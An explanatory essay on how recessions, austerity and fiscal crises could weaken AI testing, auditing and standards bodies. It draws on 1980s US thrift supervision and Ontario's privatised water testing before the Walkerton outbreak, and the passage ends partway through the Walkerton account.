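# AI oversight when governments run short of money: the effect of recessions and fiscal crises on testing, auditing and standards bodies

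## How AI oversight is paid for, and how a downturn reaches it

AI oversight is the work public bodies do to check companies that build artificial intelligence and the systems they release. It is a new area of government. Britain and the United States announced their national testing institutes in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act, a broad law on AI systems, entered into force in August 2024. Most of the bodies involved are small, and most depend on funding that a legislature or minister can cut. None has yet been through a deep recession. The best evidence of how one would affect them comes from older regulators that ran short of money, including the supervisors of American savings banks in the 1980s and Ontario's water inspectors in the 1990s.

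A body's oversight capacity is the staff, money, equipment, access and legal powers it has for checking developers and systems. A budget cut affects some of these much sooner than others. For example, a body can keep its legal powers long after it has lost all the investigators able to use them.

### What the bodies do

AI oversight has six functions. Evaluation tests a model to find out what it can do and how it fails, such as whether a new chatbot will help a novice plan a cyberattack. Auditing checks a company's records, systems and conduct against a rule or standard. An auditor might ask for logs showing that a developer ran the safety tests it had promised. In standards work, committees that usually include industry agree on technical methods, such as how to measure a face-recognition system's error rate so that two laboratories get the same answer. Incident reporting collects accounts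 of things that went wrong. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Publication makes findings available for others to use, such as a testing body's report on how easily users get round a model's safeguards. Enforcement means investigating breaches of the law and imposing orders or penalties, such as a fine on a company that concealed an incident.

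In the United States, CAISSI, the federal AI testing centre within the standards agency NIST, evaluates models and develops ways to measure them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 to autumn 2026. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive consumers about AI products, and state attorneys general enforce most state AI laws. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science and technology department, tests advanced models and publishes research on them. The data protection regulator enforces privacy law against AI companies as it does against others. In the EU, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Member states' authorities check most other AI systems, and the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the technical standards that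 the Act relies on.

### Four ways of paying

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body, usually for one year. CAISI gets its core funding this way, as part of the sum that Congress votes for NIST. This lets elected members review the body's work each year, but it also means that a three-year testing programme depends on three separate votes.

A multi-year settlement fixes budgets further ahead. The British Treasury sets departmental spending for several years at a time in a spending review, and the EU agrees a seven-year financial framework. AISI's share comes out of its department's settlement. The weakness for a small unit is that the Treasury commits the money to the department, which can still move it between directorates from year to year. A government in enough financial trouble can also reopen the settlement.

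Under an industry levy, regulated firms pay for their regulator through a compulsory fee. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, collects part of its budget from the companies whose products it reviews. In its summaries of the *Regulators' Budget* series, the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center observed that American agencies funded at least partly by fees were generally growing faster than those that depended on general appropriations. The fees may not explain the difference, because some of these agencies had also just received large new duties. A levy also needs a legal basis, and how much independence it gives the regulator depends on how the legislature designs it.

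The last route is help in kind from companies, which never appears in a budget. Companies give oversight bodies access to models before release, free computing time, and engineers who sit on standards committees at their employer's expense. For evaluation, this help can matter more than money, because a government can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to share it. Where no law requires the help, a company can withdraw it without a vote or announcement.

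### Recession, fiscal crisis, austerity and politics

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts months or longer and lowers tax revenue. A fiscal crisis is a state's inability to borrow or pay on acceptable terms, which forces rapid cuts or outside help, as in Greece in 2010. Austerity is a sustained policy of reducing a deficit, largely by cutting public spending, and a government can choose it during a recovery, as Britain's did after 2010. The three often occur in sequence, but each can occur alone. It is also hard to see in advance when cuts will stop being a choice and become forced. Rodrigo Valdés, who heads the fiscal department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in October 2026 that "tipping points are unknown" (Morningstar, *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To*, 2026).

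Governments also cut regulators because they want less regulation, even when they are not short of money. In his budget proposal for fiscal year 2018, President Trump sought to raise total spending on federal regulators by 3.4 per cent after inflation, by the Regulatory Studies Center's count, with large gains for immigration and border agencies. He also proposed to cut the Environmental Protection Agency's outlays by 26.2 per cent and its staff from 15,500 to 11,689.

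The effect of recession is much harder to isolate in the early 1980s. Real spending and staffing at American regulators fell in those years, during a severe recession and under President Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned on deregulation. Attributing the whole fall to the recession would overstate the effect of recessions on regulators.

Cuts caused by a shortage of money need different remedies from cuts made by a government that wants the regulator smaller. A levy or a reserve fund can carry a regulator through a year of poor tax receipts, but neither gives much protection against a hostile government, which can usually change the levy or empty the reserve. A shortage tends to reduce many agencies' budgets at once, so a cut confined to a few agencies suggests hostility. This is only a rough test, because a hostile government can use a deficit to justify a cut it wanted anyway.

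### The path from shock to oversight

A downturn affects government revenue first. Receipts from corporate, income and capital gains taxes drop, often within months, as firms earn less, people lose jobs and share prices fall. Spending rises over the same period without any new policy decision, because more people qualify for unemployment pay, income support and public health insurance. The government borrows to fill the gap, and the new debt adds to its interest bill.

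Of these two pressures, interest builds more slowly and is harder to relieve, though a state that has to refinance its debt often pays more soon after rates rise. AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026) reports that close to 30 per cent of the debt of Spain and the G7 countries now matures within a year. IMF staff expect American interest payments to reach 5.3 per cent of GDP, roughly what the country will spend on Social Security, its public pension. The figure was 2.8 per cent before the Covid pandemic.

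Governments cannot easily refuse to pay interest, pensions or benefits that the law guarantees, so cuts fall on discretionary spending, which legislatures vote on in each budget. In the United States this is only about a quarter of the federal budget, and defence takes around half of that. Regulators, testing centres and standards agencies compete for the rest with schools, research and transport, and they are at a disadvantage because few voters notice when a test is not run.

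The first sign of a downturn inside an oversight body is usually a hiring freeze. The workforce then shrinks by attrition, because people who leave are not replaced. If 8 per cent of staff leave each year, the body will have lost about 15 per cent of them after two years, without dismissing anyone or choosing which skills to lose. People with the best offers elsewhere tend to leave first, and at an AI testing body those are likely to be the engineers whom developers want to hire.

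The budget process itself creates further hazards for American federal agencies. Congress routinely misses its October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's funding level. New projects generally have to wait. If Congress fails to pass even a stopgap, appropriations lapse and a shutdown begins, during which work must stop unless the law excepts it or another fund pays for it. Stopgaps and shutdowns also happen in good economic times, but deficits worsen the budget disputes that cause them.

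Sequestration was harsher. In 2013 automatic across-the-board cuts took effect because Congress had failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. *A Misleading Report Obscures Sequestration's Impact on Regulators' Budgets* (Schwellenbach, 2013) records a cut of 5.1 per cent for the regulatory agencies. The American recession had ended in mid-2009, almost four years earlier. National governments that can borrow often spend more during a slump to support the economy and reduce the deficit afterwards, so an oversight body may keep its funding through a recession and lose it during the recovery.

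American states have no such interval, because most must balance their operating budgets by statute or under their constitutions. The rules vary in strictness, and states do borrow to build roads and schools, but few can run a deficit on salaries year after year. Their costs also rise in a recession as more people enrol in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that states and the federal government fund jointly. A governor whose revenue falls in autumn may have to close the gap before the following summer, first by drawing on a reserve fund, if the state has one, and then by cutting agency budgets. Cuts can therefore reach state enforcement of AI law sooner.

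### How a cut of 10 becomes a cut of half

A modest budget cut can do a lot of damage to an oversight body. For example, a body with a budget of 100 might spend 65 on permanent staff, 15 on fixed contracts such as rent and long computing leases, and 20 on new tests, travel and outside experts. If the government cuts 10, managers spare the first two items, because dismissing staff is slow, costly and bad for morale, and the contracts bind the body until they expire. The 10 per cent cut therefore halves the third item, from 20 to 10, and that item funds the work that responds to anything new.

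A flat budget can have a similar effect. Under repeated stopgap funding, for example, the total may stay at 100 while pay rises by 3 per cent a year. After three years the wage bill reaches 71 and the flexible part shrinks to 14.

| | At the start | After a cut of 10 | After three flat years, pay up 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 65 | 65 | 71 |
| Fixed contracts | 15 | 15 | 15 |
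| New tests, travel, outside experts | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 100 |

In general, the proportion of flexible work lost equals the percentage cut divided by the flexible share of the budget. A body with this budget that took the 5.1 per cent cut of 2013 in the same way would have lost about a quarter of its new testing.

Real managers do behave like this. When sequestration reached the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, its head David Michaels and his colleagues did all they could to avoid putting staff on unpaid leave. As a result, Michaels said, "we have to cut everything else." According to Schwellenbach, OSHA protected its enforcement budget by taking money from the advice it gives companies before accidents happen, and the cuts also held back its work on new safety standards. This was a defensible choice, but people outside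 the agency could barely see it.

A body can instead let its wage bill shrink. With the 8 per cent attrition assumed earlier, freezing hiring for two years would save almost exactly 10 and avoid cutting the testing budget, but it would leave 15 per cent fewer people to run the tests.

### Why totals mislead

Spending on a regulator can rise even as it checks each firm less often. Suppose a regulator's budget grows by 20 per cent while wages grow by 10 per cent and the number of firms it oversees grows by 50 per cent. It can afford 9 per cent more inspectors, but each firm will be checked 27 per cent less often.

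This kind of problem led to a dispute over the *Regulators' Budget* series. In July 2013 two of its researchers, Susan Dudley and Melinda Warren, reported that sequestration had had only a modest effect on regulatory agencies, whose outlays were on track to be 0.9 per cent higher than in 2012. Dudley had run the White House office that reviews regulations under President George W. Bush. Schwellenbach, writing for the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, replied that the report did not measure sequestration. Its figures came from the president's budget, which gave 2013 spending at the level of the continuing resolution, before the automatic cuts. He argued that subtracting the 5.1 per cent cut turned the 0.9 per cent rise into a fall of about 4.2 per cent.

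The criticism is right on this narrow point. The subtraction is crude, because sequestration cut agencies' authority to spend, and part of the effect on outlays came in later years. But a source that leaves out the cuts cannot be used to show that they were small. Later editions of the series illustrate the risk of relying on budget documents. The edition based on President Obama's last budget put regulators' 2017 spending at $70.0 billion, and the next year's edition put it at $65.9 billion.

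Schwellenbach's second objection was that the series counts border, immigration and airport security agencies as regulators. These agencies accounted for 54 per cent of the growth between 1980 and 2012. Without them, regulators' budgets grew by 122 per cent in real terms while the economy grew by 132 per cent. Relative to the economy, those budgets fell by only about 4 per cent over the period, a small decline that he took as proof that regulators were falling behind.

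His figures for finance are a far better illustration. The financial sector grew from 4.9 per cent of the American economy in 1980 to 8.3 per cent in 2006. A financial regulator whose budget had grown at the same rate as the whole economy would have had about 40 per cent less money for each dollar of financial activity by the end of that period, and AI is growing much faster than finance did.

The series is still useful. It applies one method to six decades of official figures, and its summaries report homeland security separately and state that the headline totals hide large movements in opposite directions. Its main finding also holds over the longer run. The Regulatory Studies Center reported that regulators' spending rose by 13.3 per cent and their staff by 7.4 per cent between 2009 and 2017, a period that includes sequestration, so American regulators as a group did not collapse after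 the financial crisis. Neither side's totals show whether inspectors visited a given factory, bank or laboratory as often as before, which is what matters for oversight.

### The outlook in late 2026

IMF staff do not expect a recession. In October 2026 they forecast world growth of 3.1 per cent for that year and 3.4 per cent for 2027, and US growth of 2.3 per cent in both years (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The forecasts are this high partly because heavy investment in AI has offset much of the damage from war in the Middle East and from oil at close to $100 a barrel, according to Lawder (2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

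Public finances are in worse shape than growth. Government debt worldwide is close to 100 per cent of GDP, the highest since the Second World War, and is projected to pass that mark before 2030, according to Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026). The average yield on G7 ten-year government bonds rose by more than 1.1 percentage points between February and September, to its highest level in nearly two decades, AsiaOne reported. Defence, ageing populations and subsidies against high energy prices all compete for money. In the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026), Valdés urged governments to cut deficits now, "before markets force an adjustment". A government that took this advice would squeeze its discretionary budgets even if no recession was expected. The squeeze may already have begun in the United States. The Center for American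 Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes such cuts, argued in *Domestic Discretionary Programs Have Been Dramatically Cut in Recent Years* (2026) that this part of the federal budget had atrophied over three years.

The IMF also lists a fall in AI share prices among the main near-term dangers to financial markets, alongside a jump in government bond yields and cyberattacks. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), described how losses might spread. The largest data-centre companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from those same companies, so disappointing revenue at one firm weakens several others. Such circular deals total $1.4 trillion, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). The data-centre companies have also borrowed heavily, and their share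 of new investment-grade bonds has risen from under 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years. American households and funds have more to lose than in the dot-com crash, because the US stock market is now worth 226 per cent of the country's output, compared with 132 per cent in 2001, according to *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (IMF, 2026).

The IMF's own scenario is milder than this list suggests. If investors pulled back from AI, world GDP would be up to 0.4 percentage points lower by 2028, investment 1.3 points lower and consumption 0.6 points lower, according to *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济，宏观政策“救市”空间严重受限* (葛, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Governments have handled worse slowdowns, but they now have less room to respond. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, told Yicai that there was clearly little room left for fiscal policy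 and that central banks would stay focused on inflation unless the shock pushed prices down. The long delay that protected American regulators after 2009 might therefore be shorter next time.

Unlike an ordinary recession, a correction of this kind would reduce public and industry support for AI oversight at the same time. Falling share prices would reduce tax receipts from capital gains, corporate profits and technology employees paid in stock. California would be affected early because it is home to several leading developers and relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents. Developers would lose income and investors in the same months, so a levy tied to their revenue would raise less just as appropriations came under pressure. They would also have less free computing time and fewer spare engineers to lend. Weaker developers might release fewer new models, which would reduce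 the testers' workload somewhat, but models already in use would still need checking.

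## Too few examiners: US savings and loan supervision in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in American households' savings and lent the money as home mortgages. In 1980 about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held $604 billion in assets. Their federal regulator got almost all of its income from industry fees, so a fall in tax receipts could not cut that income. It was still badly short of examiners when the industry entered the worst collapse of American financial institutions since the 1930s.

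### New powers for insolvent firms

The regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, chartered federal thrifts, wrote their rules and ran the fund that insured their deposits. It also oversaw twelve regional Home Loan Banks, which thrifts owned and borrowed from. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, gives a detailed official account of what went wrong in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, part of its history of the decade.

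A thrift's mortgages paid a fixed rate for decades, while its depositors could leave at any time for a better rate. When interest rates reached record levels at the start of the 1980s, thrifts had to pay savers more but still collected the old rates from borrowers. A $100,000 mortgage at 8 per cent might sell for only $80,000. The high rates also helped cause the recession of 1981–82. The industry made a profit of $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in combined assets were insolvent, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times the insurance fund's reserves.

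The government instead gave the thrifts time and new ways to earn money. The Bank Board lowered the capital they had to hold from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 3 per cent, and let them count doubtful items towards it. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 allowed them to make riskier loans, including loans to property developers for the full appraised value of a project. The 1980 law also raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, so even an insolvent thrift could attract large deposits from savers who had no reason to ask about its finances.

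Some thrifts then grew very quickly. Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984. Under the Board's lenient rules for new entrants, owners who put in $2 million could have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of their first year. Thrifts invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, though the FDIC thinks loans to developers probably caused most of the failures after 1982.

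### Industry money, White House ceilings

The thrift industry paid for the Bank Board. The GAO, Congress's accounting office, reported in its audit *Federal Home Loan Bank Board's Financial Statements for 1985 and 1984* (1986) that 96 per cent of the Board's $71.5 million income in 1984 came from examination fees and from assessments on thrifts, the Home Loan Banks and the insurance fund. The rest came from rent and other small items, and the Board ended the year with a surplus of $1.3 million.

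The Board could not spend this money freely. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the federal personnel office limited how many people it employed and what it paid them, and its budget also went through Congress's appropriations process. In 1984 the average thrift examiner earned $24,775, against $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve. Thrifts regularly hired away experienced examiners, which left too few to train recruits. Matching the FDIC's average would have taken a 31 per cent rise. Giving the Board's entire staff that rise would have added about $13 million a year to its pay bill, or less than one and a half cents for every $1,000 of thrift assets.

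Both the Carter and Reagan administrations restricted hiring to shrink the federal government, according to the OCC, the supervisor of national banks, and a government-wide freeze in 1980–81 made it even harder to recruit thrift examiners. Reagan's officials encouraged all the bank and thrift regulators to cut their examination staff, even though the regulated firms paid the examiners' wages. The Bank Board faced the most pressure because OMB watched its budget closely, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had more political independence.

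Some regulators also believed that computers and off-site monitoring could replace part of the work. The FDIC's field force shrank from 1,655 examiners in 1981 to 1,389 in 1984, and its bank examinations fell from 6,383 a year to 3,339. Over the same period, the number of banks on its problem list rose from 223 to 848.

The FDIC's history gives no yearly count of thrift examiners, but describes them as too few and poorly trained for the new kinds of business. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Curry and Shibut, adds that examiner resources declined in some years.

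| End of year | Insured thrifts | Assets ($ billion) | Insolvent thrifts | Assets of insolvent thrifts ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3,993 | 604 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 1981 | 3,751 | 640 | 112 | 28.5 |
| 1982 | 3,287 | 686 | 415 | 220.0 |
| 1983 | 3,146 | 814 | 515 | 284.6 |
| 1984 | 3,136 | 976 | 695 | 360.2 |
| 1985 | 3,246 | 1,068 | 705 | 358.3 |
| 1986 | 3,220 | 1,162 | 672 | 343.1 |
| 1987 | 3,147 | 1,249 | 672 | 353.8 |

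The number of thrifts hardly changed between 1982 and 1985, but their assets grew by 56 per cent. The same number of examiners would have had 36 per cent less time for each dollar of assets. A half-built office park also takes longer to assess than a home mortgage.

In California, the shortage grew worse because the state regulator depended on the industry for funding. Many of the state's largest thrifts switched to federal charters between 1980 and 1982, which reduced the regulator's funding. Its staff fell from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. Apparently to win thrifts back, the legislature gave those with state charters unlimited authority to invest in real estate from January 1983. American Diversified Savings Bank, in Lodi, grew from $11 million in assets in 1982 to $978 million in 1985.

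### Two supervisors for nearly 500 thrifts

Interest rates, property prices and the law were changing at the same time, so national figures cannot isolate the effect of staffing. Evidence from an office move in 1983 comes much closer.

The Bank Board split its oversight between examiners and supervisors. Federal examiners went through a thrift's books and reported to Washington. Supervisors, who worked for the regional Home Loan Banks, judged the quality of its loans and managers and pressed its directors to correct problems. In September 1983 the Home Loan Bank for the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The move was hasty and the relocation terms were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had to cover nearly 500 thrifts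 across 550,000 square miles.

Fewer federal examiners left, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 per cent over the next year, and many of the examinations that did take place lasted less than a day. By fiscal year 1984, trainees made up 43 per cent of the district's examiners, about twice the national share. OMB had ordered a reduction in the workforce at the end of 1983, so the district needed an exemption before it could recruit more examiners.

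Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, treated the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* because the decision had nothing to do with the health of the district's thrifts. They compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with those in the other eleven districts, which followed the same federal rules. They measured the share of assets in commercial property loans, development loans and subsidiaries that could do business the thrift itself could not. They calculated how much more this share changed in the ninth district than elsewhere after the move. The two groups had followed parallel paths in the year before the move.

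Through June 1985, thrifts in the ninth district raised the share of their assets in these investments by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere. The gap passed 7 points by the end of that year, a large increase given that the share had started at about 10 per cent. Thrifts in the district also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they used accounting devices such as goodwill more. Without these devices, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets compared with other thrifts, when the average thrift's tangible capital was less than 1 per cent of its assets.

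At the beginning of 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week review. Many thrifts had not had a full examination for two or three years. The additional risk-taking stopped when the borrowed staff arrived, and the review led to more than 500 criminal referrals.

Oil could also explain the result, since the district included Texas and Louisiana. An earlier draft, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), compared thrifts in Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri, which both produced little oil, and found an effect at least as large. Pairing each ninth-district thrift with a similar one elsewhere gave almost the same result as the main comparison. Commercial banks in the ninth district, which faced the same local economy but had different supervisors, showed no statistically significant change. The effect was also about the same for thrifts with plenty of capital as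 for those with little, so risk-taking by owners with nothing left to lose does not fully explain it.

The estimates for failures are weaker. Kandrac and Schlusche estimated how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in other districts, then applied the result to the extra risk in the ninth district. This gave about 24 additional failures at a cost of $5.4 billion, a calculation they call naive. The figure of 24 seems to assume that all of the district's nearly 500 thrifts reacted the same way, although the study measured risk-taking only at federally chartered ones.

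Failures in the district were also unusually expensive. Between 1983 and 1990 they cost 81 per cent of the failed thrifts' assets, against 36 per cent in the next-worst district. Supervisors there closed insolvent thrifts later, and buyers took on fewer of their assets, which left more bad loans with the insurance fund. Too few thrifts had failed before 1983 to compare costs before and after the move, so the collapse of property prices in the Southwest may account for part of the difference. The journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), keeps the main conclusions on risk, failure and delay.

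The study is strong evidence that supervision restrains firms. But the district lost nearly all its supervisors at once, which is far more extreme than a hiring freeze, so the study is little help in predicting what happens when a regulator loses one examiner in ten.

### The examiners leave the federal payroll

On 14 March 1985 the Bank Board voted to transfer its entire field examination staff to the twelve Home Loan Banks, and the change took effect on 6 July. The Board said in its accounts that this was a way to respond more quickly to the industry's problems. According to the FDIC, the purpose was to escape OMB's restrictions on pay and staffing. Much the same people did much the same work, but they no longer counted toward the federal headcount.

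Staffing recovered. In 1986 the number of examinations in the ninth district was back above its earlier level, and by 1989 the Home Loan Bank system had about 1,800 examiners, according to testimony by the FDIC. The drawback of moving the examiners was that they now worked for institutions owned by the thrifts they examined. The move was also open to legal challenge. In 1988 the GAO concluded that the staff of three Bank Board subsidiaries, including the office that oversaw the transferred examiners, were federal employees subject to civil service pay limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exemptions to Federal Pay Limit Called Illegal*.

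By the summer of 1985 most of the damage was done. Thrifts had added $290 billion in assets in 1983 and 1984, and new examiners could not undo loans already made. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts with $14.8 billion in assets were insolvent even under the Bank Board's lenient accounting. Two years later there were 225, with $68.1 billion in assets, and the insurance fund was also insolvent. Congress abolished the Bank Board in 1989 and gave supervision to a new Office of Thrift Supervision.

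### How much of the cost to blame on staffing

Thrift failures from 1986 to 1995 cost $152.9 billion, according to Curry and Shibut's study for the FDIC's in-house review. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of that and the industry paid the rest. Other published figures run as high as $500 billion. Some estimates include decades of interest on the money the government borrowed, which can double or triple the total. Curry and Shibut exclude this interest because the sum borrowed already equals the present value of the repayments. Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis* uses FDIC accounts from the end of 2004 and puts the direct cost to taxpayers at $124 billion.

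Roughly the first $25 billion of losses came from interest rates and existed before thrifts began their fastest growth, so a shortage of examiners cannot explain them. Better staffing also could not have closed insolvent thrifts while the insurance fund lacked the money to pay their depositors. The administration firmly opposed spending cash on the problem, and the industry fought efforts to refill the fund in 1986 and 1987.

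Hiring more examiners would not have fixed all the weaknesses in supervision. Until 1987, examiners had no authority to classify a thrift's loans by the likelihood of repayment or to make it set aside money for losses promptly. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984, so it compromised on orders and pursued only its strongest cases. Lenient accounting also delayed enforcement, because the Board had to wait until a thrift was insolvent on paper before acting. The GAO's *Thrift Failures* found that examiners had recorded serious problems at thrifts that later failed, in some cases for five years or more, and that the problems often persisted.

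The FDIC's experience with mutual savings banks supports the same conclusion. These banks had a similar interest-rate problem, and the FDIC was also losing examiners, yet their failures cost far less. The FDIC credits its larger reserves and its willingness to control weak banks strictly. It has an interest in that explanation, but the contrast suggests that the number of examiners alone did not determine the losses.

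Fraud is the most popular explanation of the crisis, and the criminal referrals of 1986 show that there was plenty of it. But the FDIC judges that most thrifts were not riddled with fraud and that few had the expertise for their new kinds of lending. Fraud is also partly a result of thin supervision, since a dishonest owner can go on longer when no examiner visits. The effects of deregulation and deposit insurance depend on supervision too. Insured depositors have little reason to watch a thrift, so the job falls to supervisors, and it becomes more important when the law lets the thrift take bigger risks. Because these causes overlap, the crisis cannot be divided neatly among them.

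The only causal estimate of the examiner shortage's cost, $5.4 billion, is about 3.5 per cent of the total. It covers a single district and leaves out both the higher cost of thrifts that would have failed anyway and the effect of milder shortages elsewhere, so the true share is probably larger. Even if it were much larger, most of the cost would still come from interest rates, bad lending rules and the decision to keep insolvent thrifts open. The shortage of examiners made those mistakes more expensive and delayed their discovery.

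### The same gap in AI oversight

Thrift examiners knew how to check home mortgages. Within about three years, the firms they oversaw could finance whole property developments, but the laws that allowed this did not strengthen supervision. An AI testing body would face a similar gap if it hired people to test chatbots that answer questions and developers then released agents that spend money and run software for their users. The work of checking each developer could multiply even if the number of developers stayed the same. A headcount ceiling would then limit the body to a staff suited to the older products, even if a levy had already raised the money to hire more people.

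The harm could take years to show. Thrifts reported combined profits of $6.6 billion from 1983 to 1985, when supervision was at its weakest, and lost $38.8 billion from 1987 to 1989. The industry's profits in 1985 were its highest of the decade, so they were a poor guide to whether the Bank Board had enough staff.

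## Testing handed to private laboratories: Ontario's water and Walkerton, 1995–2000

In 1996 the Canadian province of Ontario stopped testing drinking water for its towns as part of budget cuts, and private laboratories took over most of the work. Four years later one of them found heavy contamination in the water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people. The laboratory told the manager of the town's water utility but not the health authorities, and no law required it to notify them. The contaminated water killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill.

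### A deficit and a tax cut

The Government of Ontario's *1995 Ontario Budget Plan* (1995) described the early 1990s as "the most brutal recession in half a century". The government lost the election that June to Mike Harris's Progressive Conservatives, who had promised to balance the budget, cut $6 billion of spending and reduce provincial income tax by 30 per cent, or about $4 billion (Maclean's, 1995). In July the new finance minister announced that the deficit outlook was much worse than his predecessors had indicated in April (Eves, 1995, in *Perspectives financières et réduction des dépenses de l'Ontario*). He then cut $5.4 billion from spending for 1996–97. Even so, Maclean's (1996) put that year's expected deficit at $8.2 billion and the province's debt at $102.8 billion.

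The deficit was real, but the promised tax cut was worth two-thirds of the promised spending cuts, so the government was cutting spending partly to pay for a policy it had chosen. It also wanted fewer rules. Its Red Tape Commission, which reviewed regulations, directed 36 recommendations at the environment ministry, twice as many as at any other ministry. Walkerton is therefore a mixed case, in which a shortage of money and a dislike of regulation were both reasons to reduce oversight.

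In August 1995 the government's central agencies told the environment ministry, which oversaw town water systems, to plan for a 40 per cent budget cut in 1996–97 and another 20 per cent the year after. They did not first work out what the ministry needed to carry out its legal duties, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Ministry of the Environment Budget Reductions*. The table combines that chapter's figures with inspection rates from the inquiry's *The Provincial Government Role in Overseeing Drinking Water Systems*.

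| Fiscal year | Ministry operating spending ($ million) | Staff at year end | Water plants inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | 271 | 2,208 | 60% |
| 1995–96 | 282 | 2,065 | 30% |
| 1996–97 | 166 | 1,663 | 35% |
| 1997–98 | 165 | 1,494 | 30% |
| 1998–99 | 169 | 1,418 | 24% |
| 1999–2000 | 174 | 1,374 | 29% |

The ministry had already shrunk under the previous government. Its operating spending fell from $461 million in 1991–92, partly because some of its work moved to a separate agency. Inspections halved in 1995–96, before the largest cuts took effect, so those cuts cannot explain the whole decline. The cuts did make a recovery less likely, and in 1998 the ministry classed inspections of water plants as "optional".

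The ministry's Owen Sound office, which covered Walkerton, kept most of its staff, but other work took up more of their time. The share they spent on town water systems fell from about 10 per cent to 5 per cent. By 1999–2000 the office's environmental officers had an average of 7.7 hours a year for each of the district's 54 systems.

### From public laboratories to private ones

Before 1996, a town's water operator took samples and usually sent them to one of 17 government laboratories, four run by the environment ministry and 13 by the health ministry. Under a provincial guideline, the Ontario Drinking Water Objectives, a laboratory that found unsafe water was supposed to inform the environment ministry's local office. That office was then supposed to alert the Medical Officer of Health, the local doctor with the power to advise residents to boil their water.

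The guideline had no legal force, but this mattered less while the government ran the laboratories. Even then, it did not always work. In November 1995 a health ministry official wrote to the province's 42 health units. Of the 21 that replied, only six said the environment ministry was passing on bad results as the guideline specified.

Civil servants first proposed leaving water testing to private laboratories before the 1995 election. The environment ministry had begun charging towns for tests in 1993, and private laboratories complained that it was competing with them. In June 1995 Peter Victor, a senior official, recommended a transition of two to three years and warned that moving much faster could seriously disrupt the quality of testing. After the election the government shortened the timetable to six months, then four, then two, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to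 Enact a Notification Regulation*. In March 1996 only six private laboratories in the province were accredited for bacterial tests.

Bern Schnyder, who ran the environment ministry's laboratory branch, pointed out in 1994 that if the ministry withdrew from water testing, it would need more staff to regulate and monitor private laboratories. The ministry assigned no additional staff and did not require the laboratories to be accredited. The regulatory review alone would have taken at least a year or two, and the government did not want new regulations.

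Ontario did not make the guideline binding, although it had a good model in the rule that laboratories testing patients' blood or stool had to report certain diseases to the Medical Officer of Health within 24 hours. Some water laboratories knew the guideline but decided not to follow it because of their accreditation, which was meant to make laboratories more reliable. The international standard for accredited laboratories required them to protect clients' confidential information, and they reasoned that only a law could override that requirement.

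In January 1997 John Tooley, a supervisor in the environment ministry's Belleville office, wrote that the number of poor results reaching the ministry had "dropped dramatically" since it stopped testing. He concluded that laboratories were not reporting them. A ministry lawyer replied that a new regulation was one option, but doubted that the government would consider it. Two months later the ministry's Owen Sound office checked four laboratories and found that two were not reporting to the ministry, but took no action.

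The warning reached ministers that August, when Jim Wilson, the health minister, asked Norman Sterling, the environment minister, to change the law or assure him that health officers would hear of bad results immediately. Sterling replied in November that the guideline already dealt with the matter. Yet in July a district manager had written to the seven laboratories serving Simcoe County, asking them to fax bad results straight to the health unit, and at least one that had been withholding such results began to report them.

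### May 2000

Walkerton's first private laboratory followed the guideline voluntarily. Its president, a former ministry microbiologist, had founded it after the ministry closed his laboratory. In April 2000 it gave up routine bacterial testing because competitors were forcing it to cut costs, and the town's utility switched to A&L Canada Laboratories. A&L mainly served farmers, had no microbiologist on staff, and did not know about the guideline.

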